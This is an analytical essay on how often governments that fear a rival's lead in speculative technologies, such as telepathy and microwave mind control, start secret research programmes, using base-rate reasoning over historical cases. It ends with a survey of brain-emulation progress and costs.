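Governments have also made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rivals. Belfield mentions that the United States expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, helped greatly by spies inside the Manhattan Project. The United States also gave up its biological weapons programme and signed a treaty in 1972 with the Soviet Union, which secretly expanded its own. An American official who had learned from the missile gap to distrust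 alarming reports about the Soviets would have been wrong about the largest biological weapons programme in history.

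## What the cases share and where they differ

Six of the nine responses in this table concerned technologies that nobody had shown to work, and the other three concerned weapons based on known science.

| Response | Feared lead | Evidence about the rival | Peak scale | Duration | What ended it | Did the technology work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKUltra | Soviet and Chinese mind control | Prisoners' confessions, second-hand reports | First budget $300,000; peak unknown | 1953 to mid-1960s | Fear of scandal | No |
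| Soviet psychic research | American telepathy | A magazine hoax | Disputed; perhaps 7 million rubles a year | About 1960 to 2003 | Unclear | No good evidence |
| Stargate | Soviet psychic research | Films, unreliable budget figures | Under $1 million a year on average | 1972–95 | An evaluation that found it useless for spying | Not for spying |
| Project Pandora | A Soviet microwave weapon | A real beam, published research | Under $1 million a year on average | 1965–70 | Critical reviews, worries about human tests | No reliable effect |
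| Havana syndrome investigations | A foreign energy weapon | Symptoms, disputed intelligence | Over $10 million for one device | Since 2016 | Continuing | Unknown |
| Trade limits on a Chinese academy | Brain-control weapons | Military writings; any intelligence is secret | No research | Since 2021 | No announced end | Unknown |
| Manhattan Project | A German atomic bomb | German scientific talent | 0.4 per cent of GDP | 1942–46 | Handover to a civilian commission | Yes |
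| American missile build-up | Soviet ICBMs | Tests and Sputnik, but hardly any launch sites | $3.8 billion a year proposed, including other defences | From 1957 | Photographs ended the scare in 1961, but not the build-up | Yes |
| Soviet biological weapons | A secret American programme | A real programme until 1969, then false messages | 40 to 50 facilities | Expanded about 1971; officially ended 1992 | Defectors, foreign pressure, the Soviet collapse | Yes |

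Spending in these cases follows the evidence that a technology could work much more closely than the evidence of what a rival was doing. American instruments had measured the Moscow Signal, but Pandora stayed small. The Manhattan Project became one of the largest secret efforts in history, although Germany had no serious bomb programme for most of the project's life. Its physicists overestimated the German effort, but they had good reason to believe that splitting atoms could release enormous energy, and they were correct.

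The last column needs some care, because nobody had built an atomic bomb when Roosevelt approved the project. The bomb worked partly because the United States spent $2.2 billion on it. A large budget can be a response to good prospects, but it can also help turn a sound idea into a working machine.

### When a long shot is worth the money

A variant of the rule for responding to a missile gap may explain much of the difference in size. A programme looks worthwhile when *p* × *V* exceeds *C*, where *p* is now the chance of success, *V* is the value at stake, and *C* is again the cost.

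If success would be worth $10 billion, spending $1 million a year makes sense when each year's work has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, while spending $1 billion a year requires a chance of more than 1 in 10. The Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would be about $120 billion a year in today's American economy of about $30 trillion. Belfield's lower figure of $84 billion fits an economy of $21 trillion. Spending $120 billion a year to gain $10 billion would not be worthwhile even if success were certain. With a 1 in 10 chance, success would have to be worth more than $1.2 trillion to justify one year's spending at that level.

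This calculation can describe officials' choices even if they never do it. The two thresholds call for different kinds of argument. Few experts could show that telepathy has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, because nobody can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million by judgement alone. A sceptic therefore has trouble stopping a cheap programme. But anyone who claims a 1 in 10 chance will have to produce some results, which other people can check.

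Fear of a rival can raise *V*, because success now includes avoiding a defeat, and *p*, because the rival may know something. Suppose an official gives telepathy a 1 in 100,000 chance of being real and then learns of a Soviet programme. If the Soviets were twenty times as likely to run one if telepathy worked than if it didn't, the chance rises to about 1 in 5,000. That is enough to justify $1 million a year, but nowhere near enough to justify $1 billion. Twenty is probably far too high, since both superpowers paid for telepathy research without good evidence that it worked.

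The same reasoning may apply to newer technologies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it. They are discussing whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI programme, which is about as drastic as a response can get. The 1972 American intelligence report on Soviet psychic weapons also acknowledged that its warnings sounded like science fiction. But the CIA's first full study of remote viewing, which began that October, cost only about $50,000, so officials could pay for it without being convinced.

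One objection to the formula is that it seems to justify almost any cheap idea. If the imagined prize is large enough, astrology might pass, and so might a thousand other projects, which at $1 million a year each would cost $1 billion a year.

Agencies don't fund every long shot because officials have limited attention. Besides money, an odd project needs somebody to manage it and perhaps explain it to a newspaper. Nobody ever weighs *p* against *C* for most long shots. Reports about a rival help determine which few get that consideration.

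Van Dyke and Juncosa wrote RAND's briefing on telepathy, for example, as part of a series that ARPA's director requested on fields where American and Soviet research differed substantially. A field that both countries ignored would not have qualified, however promising it was. The formula helps explain how much a government spends on an unlikely idea, but something like a rival's interest is needed to explain why it funds telepathy rather than astrology.

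The Soviet torsion-field programme fits this account badly. According to Kernbach, Nikolai Ryzhkov, the head of the Soviet government, answered a 1986 memo on the technology with "Take steps to organize the works". The programme's promoter later wanted 500 million rubles over about five years. With 10 billion rubles at stake, spending 100 million a year would require a 1 in 100 chance of success. The case for the technology depended heavily on the researchers' own special detectors.

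Perhaps the plan got so far because of its many promised uses, from new communications to earthquake forecasts. Each added use made the potential benefits look larger without making the basic claim more likely to be true. Most of the 500 million was probably never spent, so the programme is weak evidence that governments will fund unproven ideas on the scale of a crash programme. But it shows that a national leader can approve such a programme without waiting for an independent test.

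### Why officials expect the worst

Officials also have to judge what the rival is doing, and they tend to make the same kinds of mistake. In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, Jervis (1968) proposed that leaders generally see other states as more hostile than they are. Some officials think it is their job to be suspicious, and many think it is safer to assume the worst. People who know they mean no harm also find it hard to believe that anyone could fear them.

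Jervis based this on his impression of historical cases, not a count. He also warned that correcting the error might not serve a state's interests. Leaders may accept a fairly high chance of an unnecessary arms race if they think that wrongly trusting an enemy would be far worse. By similar reasoning, an official can believe that the Soviets probably have nothing and still have a reason to fund a cheap programme.

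Jervis's most basic hypothesis is that people fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman asked people to identify playing cards, some of which were the wrong colour for their suit. People found the miscoloured cards harder to recognise and sometimes mistook them for normal ones. Once someone had a little support for a guess, nothing seemed able to change it.

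Training can have a similar effect. In another experiment, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. Jervis points out that the result does not show which group was more accurate. But it suggests that an intelligence officer who has spent years looking for Soviet threats will find them more readily than a newcomer.

Three of his other hypotheses fit the psychic research cases well. One is that governments see a rival's actions as more centralised and coordinated than they are. The 1972 intelligence report described a large, organised Soviet effort, but Van Dyke and Juncosa found mostly hobbyists.

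People also overlook how well their evidence fits other explanations. In 1940 the British and Norwegians detected German ships on their way to invade Norway. They expected the Germans to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' initial course fitted that too, so they became more confident in their mistaken view. The CIA made a similar mistake in 1977, when it took poor published Soviet research as a sign of better secret work.

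The third concerns the lessons of history. Jervis argues that a bad experience makes a state more likely to see the same danger in a new situation, even if the old case doesn't change the odds. American officials thought of the Moscow Signal when diplomats fell ill in Havana. The comparison was worth making because Moscow had once aimed microwaves at an embassy. But the best study of the Moscow staff found no sign that the beam had harmed them, so the precedent supported the weapon theory only half as much as it seemed to.

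The officials were not necessarily irrational. Jervis thinks everyone, including scientists, needs some fixed beliefs to make sense of events. He notes that Winston Churchill was no more open-minded about Hitler than Neville Chamberlain, since both fitted the evidence to what they already thought, though Churchill happened to be right.

Misperception also differs from threat inflation, which means exaggerating a danger on purpose, for example to win money. The 1972 report used a company's sales proposal as a source, and that company had a reason to exaggerate. The CIA officials who agreed to spend $240,000 on a supposed stock of LSD, however, seem to have been sincerely frightened. Misperception and inflation often occur together, because an honest official may pass on a salesman's inflated figure.

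The missile gap is harder to explain by psychology alone. The Army, the Navy and the Air Force read the same intelligence and all had reason to fear a Soviet attack, but the Army and Navy gave much lower estimates than the Air Force, whose budget depended on bombers and missiles. If fear had been the main cause of the error, it should have affected all three about equally. The Soviet biological weapons programme is a different kind of exception, because the United States underestimated its size.

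### How two programmes justify each other

When a state tries to protect itself, it can alarm its rival, whose response then seems to confirm the original fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) traces it to the lack of any authority above states that could enforce their agreements. A government can't be sure that a peaceful neighbour will stay peaceful, so it arms, and the neighbour has the same worry.

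Ordinary weapons pose a real danger to the other side, since even a missile built for defence can destroy a city. A telepathy laboratory threatens nobody if telepathy doesn't work, but a rival that can't see inside it may not know that it has failed. The rumour about the *Nautilus* shows that a rival can feel threatened even by a laboratory that doesn't exist.

Kernbach thinks researchers in each country probably used the other's work to argue for funding. If so, each government was treating the other's spending as a sign that the subject had promise, when some of that spending was a reaction to its own. Two programmes can sustain each other this way for years without either producing a useful result. Governments can guard against this by asking why the rival programme started. A Soviet laboratory that opened because of a French magazine article, rather than a Soviet discovery, would not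 be evidence for telepathy.

Jervis suggests that when a rival does something unwelcome, governments usually attribute it to the rival's own motives and overlook their own part in provoking it. Van Dyke and Juncosa were an exception, because they warned that an American psychic programme might lead to more Soviet funding.

It is also hard to study a threat without appearing to create one. To learn whether a microwave beam could control behaviour, Pandora's scientists had to try to change behaviour with one, which is also how a weapons programme would begin. Stargate combined assessments of foreign research with its own spying. A Soviet officer who learned of either programme could reasonably have thought it was offensive.

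Jervis's earlier article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, argues that states are more likely to cooperate when being cheated would do them little harm and when each expects the other to cooperate. Both conditions were weak for speculative mind technologies. Officials imagined that a rival with working mind control could do terrible damage, and they had no good way to check what a rival was doing. Continuing a small programme cost almost nothing by comparison, so they were under little pressure to negotiate.

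Rosato (2026) goes further in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* and argues that great powers are always in this position and almost always compete as a result. That may be true, but cost and evidence better explain why the United States spent under $1 million a year on remote viewing and billions on missiles, because a constant pressure can't account for the difference.

Some programmes did not depend on a rival. The Soviet defence ministry's predecessor reportedly paid for telepathy research in the 1930s, long before the *Nautilus* story. The American Institutes for Research thought the American government had been interested in remote viewing mainly because it might be used to gather intelligence. That reason would have applied even if the Soviets had never studied the subject.

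The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most serious exception, because it grew after the United States had closed its own. Jervis says that in a true security dilemma both sides should welcome ways to reduce the danger. The 1972 treaty offered such a way, and Soviet leaders signed it while expanding their programme.

Perhaps the Soviets were too suspicious to believe any promise without inspections. This would fit what Jervis calls a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would settle for safety but nothing available can make them feel safe. Or perhaps they simply wanted the weapons. Jervis warns that behaviour alone rarely shows whether a state is acting from fear or ambition, and the Soviet records from the time of the decision are still secret. A third possible motive, which had little to do with fear or ambition, was Soviet scientists' wish to modernise their biology.

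### Secrecy and outside review

Outsiders improve research by criticising it and trying to repeat it. Hyman argues that even a careful laboratory's findings count for nothing until other laboratories can reproduce them. Remote viewing research seldom reached the stage of outside replication. According to UC Davis, only two peer-reviewed papers came out between the programme's start and 1989, a period of about 17 years.

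The sponsors also shaped the research. Hyman says the chief scientist had to add variables to his experiments to satisfy the sponsors, so ten studies tried to answer far too many questions. Reviewers at an academic journal might have told him to answer one question properly first.

Secrecy made the sceptics' work harder too. Van Dyke and Juncosa had to be discreet about RAND's involvement, which limited the sources they could use. They left out a Czech defector's allegations about Soviet military and secret police interest in the paranormal because they did not yet have access to the relevant intelligence. Their criticism of the Soviet budget figures was sound, but believers could reply that the pair had not seen the secret files.

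Open research doesn't reliably end weak ideas, however. Parapsychologists have worked in public since the nineteenth century, and Hyman describes how their best evidence has kept changing. The first president of the Society for Psychical Research, founded in London in 1882, thought that experiments with the Creery sisters should convince any sceptic. Later researchers abandoned those experiments as flawed. They relied on J. B. Rhine's card-guessing tests from the 1930s, then on newer telepathy experiments, and dropped each in turn.

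Public criticism did change minds outside the field. Several scientists tried and failed to repeat Rhine's results, and Hyman thinks this did more than anything else to turn scientists against parapsychology, but the believers carried on. Secrecy may therefore mainly affect who decides on funding. Sceptical scientists would probably have had a say in an open competition for grants, but a secret programme could avoid asking them.

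Two of the cases show that a review matters only if someone with authority acts on it. Pandora was secret, but ARPA had a committee of mostly outside scientists review it and asked RAND for a separate opinion. ARPA ended the project within about two years of setting up the committee. The National Research Council published a damning review of parapsychology in 1988, but Stargate lasted another seven years.

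When the CIA asked the National Research Council for a new review of Stargate in 1995, the council refused. A CIA memo says that John Swets, who had chaired the council's 1988 study, believed it had already settled the matter. He may have been right about the science, but the refusal meant that the CIA had to find another evaluator before deciding what to do with the programme, and the council lost a chance to influence that decision.

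### One willing sponsor is enough

A cheap programme is easier to fund, whatever its merits, because only one agency has to agree to pay for it. Suppose five agencies could each afford it alone, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If a programme is so expensive that all five must agree, the chance is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000.

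The numbers are invented, and real agencies influence one another. An agency that knows four others have refused should be more cautious. But it may not know why they refused, because their reasons may be secret, or it may decide that the other agencies lacked imagination. The CIA, the Navy, the Air Force, the Army and the DIA all paid for remote viewing at some point, and the programme outlasted several sponsors who gave up on it.

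Individuals helped to keep it going. Kress had early doubts, but after the CIA withdrew he wrote a memo recommending a similar programme and warning that ignoring the phenomenon "would be a mistake which will be regretted". Congressman Charlie Rose, who chaired a subcommittee of the House intelligence committee, became a vocal supporter and kept asking for news.

Soviet officials could also choose which expert to believe. Kernbach reports that in 1972 the Czechoslovak interior ministry asked Moscow to help investigate metal devices built by Robert Pavlita, who said they stored energy from living things. Moscow sent a well-known sceptic from the Academy of Sciences and an officer from the KGB. The sceptic wrote critical reports, but the officer became very interested. If either man's organisation could fund the work, one favourable opinion might be enough for it to go ahead.

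The same research institutes could receive orders from senior officials. In 1980 the Academy's leadership and the state science committee commissioned a radio-engineering institute to study the physical fields around living bodies, including the body of a healer known as Juna. Kernbach links such orders to contacts between psychics and the authorities, and repeats an unconfirmed belief that Juna knew Leonid Brezhnev. Measuring the heat or electrical activity of a human body is ordinary science, so the institute could have learned something useful even if Juna had no special powers.

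The Soviet biological weapons programme needed several ministries and the national leadership, so sponsorship alone could not have sustained it. Large programmes are harder to start, but so many people come to depend on them that they may also be more difficult to end.

A determined sponsor can fail with a small programme too. Richard Cesaro had White House interest and a real Soviet beam to support his case for studying microwave weapons, but his evidence did not hold up under outside review. That evidence was easier to check than a remote viewer's sketches, because a reviewer could compare the days when a monkey stopped pressing its lever with the days when the food dispenser broke down.

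## How often fear of a rival leads to a programme

In six well-known cases, a state that feared a rival's lead ran a secret programme: MKUltra, the Soviet psychic research that revived around 1960, Stargate, Project Pandora, the Manhattan Project and the expansion of Soviet biological weapons. The American missile build-up isn't included because much of it was public. The rate in these cases is 100 per cent, but that doesn't make it certain that the next such fear will lead to a programme.

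The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating a rate from a short record:

(successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

The rule assumes that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. In effect, it adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Six programmes in six cases gives an estimate of 7/8, or 0.88. On the same assumption, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is above 0.65.

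Laplace's rule allows for having few cases, but not for a biased way of choosing them, and this list is badly biased.

### Cases chosen for their outcome

These six cases are famous because each involved a programme. If a government had received a worrying report about Soviet telepathy in 1960 and taken no action, there would have been no Senate hearing and probably no book.

Belfield's *Are you really in a race?* warns against racing a rival who isn't competing. A reader called Stefan objected that the essay drew its lessons from two cases that fitted them and barely mentioned the cases that didn't. Belfield conceded that he hadn't defined "the universe of cases", and that critics could accuse him of "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one wants to explain. He said he had meant to give people two cautionary stories to remember, not to measure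 how often states race by mistake, and that he would like someone to measure it.

Asking for more examples doesn't remove the bias. When Belfield asked, another reader suggested Japan's biological weapons programme. It supposedly began because the Japanese took Western writers' calls for a ban on germ warfare as a sign that the West already had such weapons. That may be a good example, but it probably came to mind because Japan went on to build a programme.

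Kahneman's textbook forecast avoided this problem because Seymour Fox recalled teams that had started writing a curriculum, so his figures included the 40 per cent that never finished. If Kahneman had asked a publisher instead, he might have heard only about finished books. To learn how often fear leads to a programme, we would similarly need a list of alarms that someone drew up without looking at whether a programme followed.

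### Governments that looked and stopped

There is no such list, but there are some records of governments that tried an odd idea briefly and gave it up.

In 1962 the US Air Force tested extrasensory perception at Endicott College in Massachusetts, using VERITAC, a machine that generated random digits from 0 to 9. The college's article *stranger things* describes how students tried either to predict the next digit or to perceive one that the machine had already chosen and displayed in another room. All the students were women, because the researchers had read that women might be more intuitive. Testing ran from 22 January to 31 May, and 37 of the 45 students completed it. They gave 80,000 responses in total, and the researchers found no evidence of extrasensory perception. The Air Force released the report in May 1963.

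That was a strong negative result. Random guessing would produce about 8,000 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(80,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 85. A success rate of 10.5 per cent instead of 10 would have added 400 correct answers, nearly five standard deviations more than chance predicts. A believer could still object that the students had no special gift. One talented student who was right 15 per cent of the time would have added only about 108 correct answers, which would be easy to miss in the total, though her own score would have been far above chance.

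Britain's Ministry of Defence approved a smaller study in 2001, a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It cost £18,000, according to The Register's *UK forces tested, rejected psychic techniques* (2007). When experienced psychics declined to take part, the ministry recruited novices and asked them to describe photographs sealed in envelopes.

SPYSCAPE's *Spies, Psychic Power and the Mystical Hunt for Osama bin Laden*, which quotes the declassified file, reports 18 sessions. In five of them (28 per cent), the researchers thought the subject "may have accessed some feature of the target". One woman whose target was a wine glass described a Japanese flag, a car and a beach. A long description will share some feature with almost any photograph, so five weak matches mean little unless somebody also compares the descriptions with the wrong photographs. The researchers concluded that the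 novices were almost completely unsuccessful. The Ministry of Defence (2015) later wrote that this was its only study of remote viewing and that it planned no more.

The British military had already tried dowsing, the supposed ability to find hidden things with a rod. Clarke (2015), in *British Army tried to harness ‘supernormal’ powers in WW2*, describes files he found in the National Archives. In a 1940 trial, a dowser failed to detect a large gas main two feet under the gardens of the National Physical Laboratory. In 1968, dowsers searched a dummy minefield in Dorset, on foot and on maps, and found none of its 400 explosives.

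Kress's article in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (1977) adds two American examples. In 1961 the CIA's technical office became interested in extrasensory perception and commissioned a review from Stephen Abrams, who ran a parapsychology laboratory in Oxford. Abrams wrote that the ability was real but that nobody understood or could control it. The review interested CIA officers, but they took no further action for a decade.

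The Army Materiel Command, which equips American soldiers, became curious because of the Vietnam War. Some "point men", who walked at the front of patrols, lost far fewer men to traps and ambushes than average. The Army tested a group of them extensively and found no explanation, except perhaps a paranormal one. Its officers met with the CIA a few times, but the CIA did not hear from them after that.

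If we add the Air Force test, the British remote-viewing study, the Abrams review and the Army's interest in point men as four cases without a programme, six of the ten cases led to a programme. Laplace's rule then gives 7/12, or 0.58, and the true rate has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 0.35 and 0.80. Counting the two dowsing trials in the same way would lower the estimate to 0.50.

### What counts as a case

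Three of the four added cases probably don't belong, although the estimate of 0.58 looks more believable than 0.88. The estimate is about states that fear a rival is ahead, and these three cases show little sign of that fear. A former ministry official guessed that the British wanted to find Osama bin Laden. The Army was interested in its own soldiers. Kress attributes the Abrams review to accumulating reports of psychic abilities and doesn't mention a Soviet lead.

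That leaves the Air Force test, which the Endicott article links to worries about Soviet research. The link is plausible, but the passages the article quotes from the Air Force report describe how the researchers ran the test. With six programmes in seven cases, the estimate is 0.78.

The estimate also depends on how small or short a programme can be. The secret £18,000 British study fits the definition of an exploratory programme. If it and the Air Force test both count, the ten cases include eight programmes and the estimate is 0.75. If a programme must last several years, the ten cases include six.

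The answer also depends on how long one waits, because a count that stops early will record many delays as refusals. After the Abrams review, the CIA took no action until 1972, when its technical office started paying SRI. The Air Force found nothing with VERITAC but was funding SRI's psychic research by 1977. If, for illustration, a worried state had a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme in any given year, the chance that it had started one would be 41 per cent after five years and 88 per cent after twenty.

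Finally, one could count agencies or whole states. By 1977 at least seven American agencies had considered psychic research. The CIA, the Navy, the Air Force, DARPA and NASA had each paid for some. Targ, Cole and Puthoff's *Development of Techniques to Enhance Man/Machine Communication* describes the work that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory hired SRI to do in April 1973. The Army Materiel Command had dropped the subject, and the DIA was interested but treated it as a low priority. Five in seven gives an estimate of 0.67 for agencies. If one counts states instead, all of this is a single case, the United States, which had a programme.

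Counting agencies produces a longer list, but the entries are not independent evidence. According to a CIA memo, two Navy offices had "independently decided" to support extensions of the CIA's research. They may have decided without pressure, but they were responding to the CIA's results and hiring its contractor.

The Abrams review is hard to classify in either kind of count. It was probably an MKUltra subproject, which would make it a refusal within a programme already counted as a success.

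### Programmes and refusals that stay hidden

Even with perfect definitions, the known cases would be a poor sample. Programmes are easier to discover than refusals because they leave contracts, payments and former employees, while a refusal may leave only one memo.

A simple formula can correct for this. Let *s* be the share of known cases in which the state started a programme. Let *a* be the probability that a programme becomes known, and *b* the probability that a refusal does. The true rate is then

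*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *s*)*a*)

Suppose that *s* is 0.8, *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.1. The formula gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.12), or 0.4. To see why, imagine 100 alarms that lead to 40 programmes and 60 refusals. Historians learn of 24 of the programmes and 6 of the refusals. From these 30 cases, they conclude that 80 per cent of alarms lead to programmes, which is twice the true figure.

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured *a* or *b*. The table shows how much the answer depends on them when the observed share is 0.8.

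| Chance that a programme becomes known (*a*) | Chance that a refusal becomes known (*b*) | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.89 |

The observed share depends on *a* and *b* only through their ratio. If programmes and refusals are equally hard to discover, the observed share is right, however many cases are missing.

*b* is probably low. The Army Materiel Command's loss of interest is on record because the CIA had its own programme and Kress, who ran it, wrote its history. If every American agency had turned the subject down, he would have had no article to write. The refusals we know about therefore come mostly from states that had a programme elsewhere in government, and states that refused completely are the most likely to be missing from the record.

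But *a* could also be too low, because some secret programmes may never have become public. MKUltra's financial records survived only by accident. In Britain, an October 2001 document ordered that nothing should reveal the Ministry of Defence's part in the remote-viewing trial. The public learned of the trial in 2007 through a freedom-of-information request, which would not have been possible in the Soviet Union.

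Evidence of secret Soviet work could be almost impossible to interpret. *Parapsychological Weapon* (1977), an informal note from the National Security Agency's files, lists several explanations that people who knew Soviet methods offered after the KGB detained the journalist Robert Toth in June 1977. The Soviets might have made a breakthrough and wanted to see who in the West reacted. They might have been warning Westerners to keep away from sensitive work. Or they might have been pretending to be interested, clumsily enough that the West would suspect a trick. The detention was compatible with a successful secret programme and with no programme at all, so it was almost useless for counting programmes.

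Hidden programmes probably matter most outside the United States. Many American files are now open, so *a* is likely to be fairly high for American cases, and the correction should lower the rate. For the Soviet Union, China and other closed states, both probabilities may be so small that nobody can tell whether the bias is upward or downward.

### Cases that influenced one another

Laplace's rule also assumes that each case is independent, but the American and Soviet programmes influenced each other. The *Nautilus* hoax helped Soviet researchers get money, and Soviet films helped SRI get money from the CIA. Van Dyke and Juncosa found that by early 1973 American parapsychologists were starting to follow Soviet research and try some of the same instruments.

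MuckRock's *CIA feared a widening "psychic gap" with the Soviets* describes a report by the US Army's 902nd Military Intelligence Group. The report's writer believed that the United States had successfully used psychic techniques to collect intelligence, and concluded from this that the Soviets probably had too. If the Soviets reasoned the same way, one programme could be enough to produce another.

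The British study was not separate either. The ministry based its method on the American one and downloaded a remote-viewing manual from the internet.

One way to allow for this is to treat linked programmes as a single case. MKUltra, Stargate, Pandora and the Soviet psychic research all came out of the same rivalry, and some of them shared officials or ideas. If they count as one episode, the six cases become three, and Laplace's rule gives 0.80. That is not much lower than 0.88, but the estimate is much less certain. There is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is above 0.47, compared with 0.65 before.

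The six cases probably shouldn't be treated as one, because the CIA, ARPA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences each made their own decisions and could have refused. Together, the six provide more evidence than three independent cases would, but less than six independent cases would.

If one state's programme makes the other's more likely, no fixed rate applies to every alarm. An alarm would be more likely to lead to a programme when the rival really has one, or is convincingly rumoured to have one, than when an official is only speculating about what the rival might do.

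### What a better count would need

Forecasting from a reference class works best with many similar cases whose outcomes are all recorded. But states have seldom feared a rival's lead in controlling or reading minds, and the records of those cases are incomplete.

A wider class would contain more cases, but using it might mean answering a different question. It could include every case in which a state feared a rival's lead in any weapon, from battleships to cyber attacks, both of which Belfield mentions as possible comparisons. But most of those weapons worked, or clearly could, and a state's response to a rival's battleships may be a poor guide to its response to a rival's telepaths. This is the reference class problem that Hájek describes.

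Even so, a class is more useful if its members share the features that affect the decision, such as the cost of a first study and the quality of the evidence that the technology could work. Cost matters so much that small and large programmes need separate rates.

A few dozen cases of alarm about a rival would be enough to start estimating how often alarm leads to a programme. Some might come from the series that included the RAND briefing on parapsychology. ARPA chose the fields in that series because Soviet and American research differed, before anyone knew how the United States would respond. A historian could take every field in which the Soviets seemed to be ahead and check whether an American agency started or expanded a programme in the next ten years.

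Such a count would cover only American decisions and could miss secret programmes. Most of the fields were presumably ordinary science, in which the United States already did some research. But the count would include the refusals, which the famous cases leave out.

### Separate rates for small and large programmes

The most relevant cases for exploratory programmes are those in which a state feared a rival's lead in a speculative mind technology. Four of these fears led to research programmes: MKUltra, Soviet psychic research, Stargate and Pandora. A fifth, about China's supposed brain-control weapons, led the United States to impose trade limits instead. The count leaves out Havana syndrome because it's too early to classify the response. The observed share in the table above is therefore four in five, or 0.8.

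The visibility correction changes the estimated rate from 80 per cent to anywhere between 40 and about 90 per cent, depending on the inputs. That is a reasonable range for a superpower that has a decade or more to respond to a rival it believes is ahead. The rate seems more likely to fall in the upper half of the range if a brief paid study counts as a programme, since agencies have funded such studies on very little evidence. It is probably lower for smaller states. Britain, which had much less money, spent £18,000 and stopped, though it may not have feared a rival at all.

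None of these mind technologies led to a crash programme. The four research programmes, the Air Force test, the British study, the Havana investigations and the trade limits all stayed far below that scale. With no crash programmes in eight cases, Laplace's rule puts the chance of one at 1/10, but that figure is above zero only because the rule adds an imaginary success. With no cases at all, the rule would give 50 per cent, which is absurd for telepathy.

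The true rate is probably well below 10 per cent, and perhaps below 1 per cent. Hidden cases are less of a problem here, because a crash programme employs so many people that it is hard to conceal for decades. Each small programme is also a case in which a government took an interest but did not spend more.

For weapons based on known science, the estimated chance that fear of a rival leads to a programme depends heavily on which cases count. Of the three main cases, only the Manhattan Project was clearly both secret and a crash programme. The missile build-up was large but mostly public, and the Soviet biological programme was secret, but there are no reliable figures for its budget. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.4 if one case in three qualifies and 0.8 if all three do.

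Both figures are too high if historians remember these cases because they were so large. If every crash programme eventually becomes known, but only one in ten of the alarms that didn't lead to one does, correcting for this reduces 0.4 to about 0.06. A range of 6 to 80 per cent is too wide to be much use as a forecast, and adding a few more famous weapons to the list would not narrow it.

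## What the record predicts for brain emulation

Brain emulation has already come further than telepathy research ever did. Researchers can copy the wiring of an insect's brain, run it on a computer and produce recognisable behaviour. A working copy of a human brain is probably decades away and would cost billions of dollars. How governments respond will depend partly on how close their rivals seem to be.

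### Where emulation stands in late 2026

The largest complete wiring diagram, or connectome, maps the 166,700 neurons in a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. An international team published it in September 2026, and anyone can download it. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Reconstructing the fly connectome took 44 years of human labour, even with AI helping to trace the cells, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, an announcement from MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project.

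The map is complete in that it covers every neuron, but many of the connections still need checking. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), an article on a technology blog, reports that only 40.1 per cent of the connections have a proofread neuron at both ends.

Nothing comparable exists for a mammal. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest dense reconstruction from a mouse in 2025 was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. In a human sample of similar size, researchers had fully proofread 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells. A scientist on the mouse project told Zimmer (2025) of the *New York Times* that mapping the human brain would not happen "anytime soon".

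Recordings of living brains are even less complete. Nobody has recorded 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, the most anyone has recorded at once is roughly half, for a few minutes.

The best simulations are of flies. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons describes a 2024 model from Berkeley that used an earlier fly map of about 140,000 neurons. The researchers fed simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread through the wiring. The results matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, though most of the virtual brain was silent. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected a similar model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and searched for food. Eon reported 91 per cent accuracy, but Nexithon Technologies points out that this figure covers only a handful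 of behaviours. The virtual fly cannot learn, because its connections never change.

Schons thinks a real emulation needs hormones and similar signals, some cells other than neurons, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these.

Schons considers a 2024 simulation at Fudan University in China the closest thing so far to a model of a whole human brain. It had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and ran at 1/120 of natural speed on about 14,000 graphics processors. The researchers had no human wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which was far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave the neurons an average of 600 synapses each, a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

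### What it would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics*. Schons gives its estimates as $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Since then, a tool from Google Research has cut the proofreading work by a factor of about 80. Other groups have learned to swell brain tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses, a method called expansion microscopy. Schons now gives these rough estimates:

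| Goal | Cost | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Insect or young fish emulation | About $100 million | 3–8 years |
| First mouse wiring diagram | $100 million to the low hundreds of millions | About 5 years |
| First mouse emulation | About $1 billion | 2030s |
| First human wiring diagram | About $100 billion | No date given |
| First human emulation | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s |

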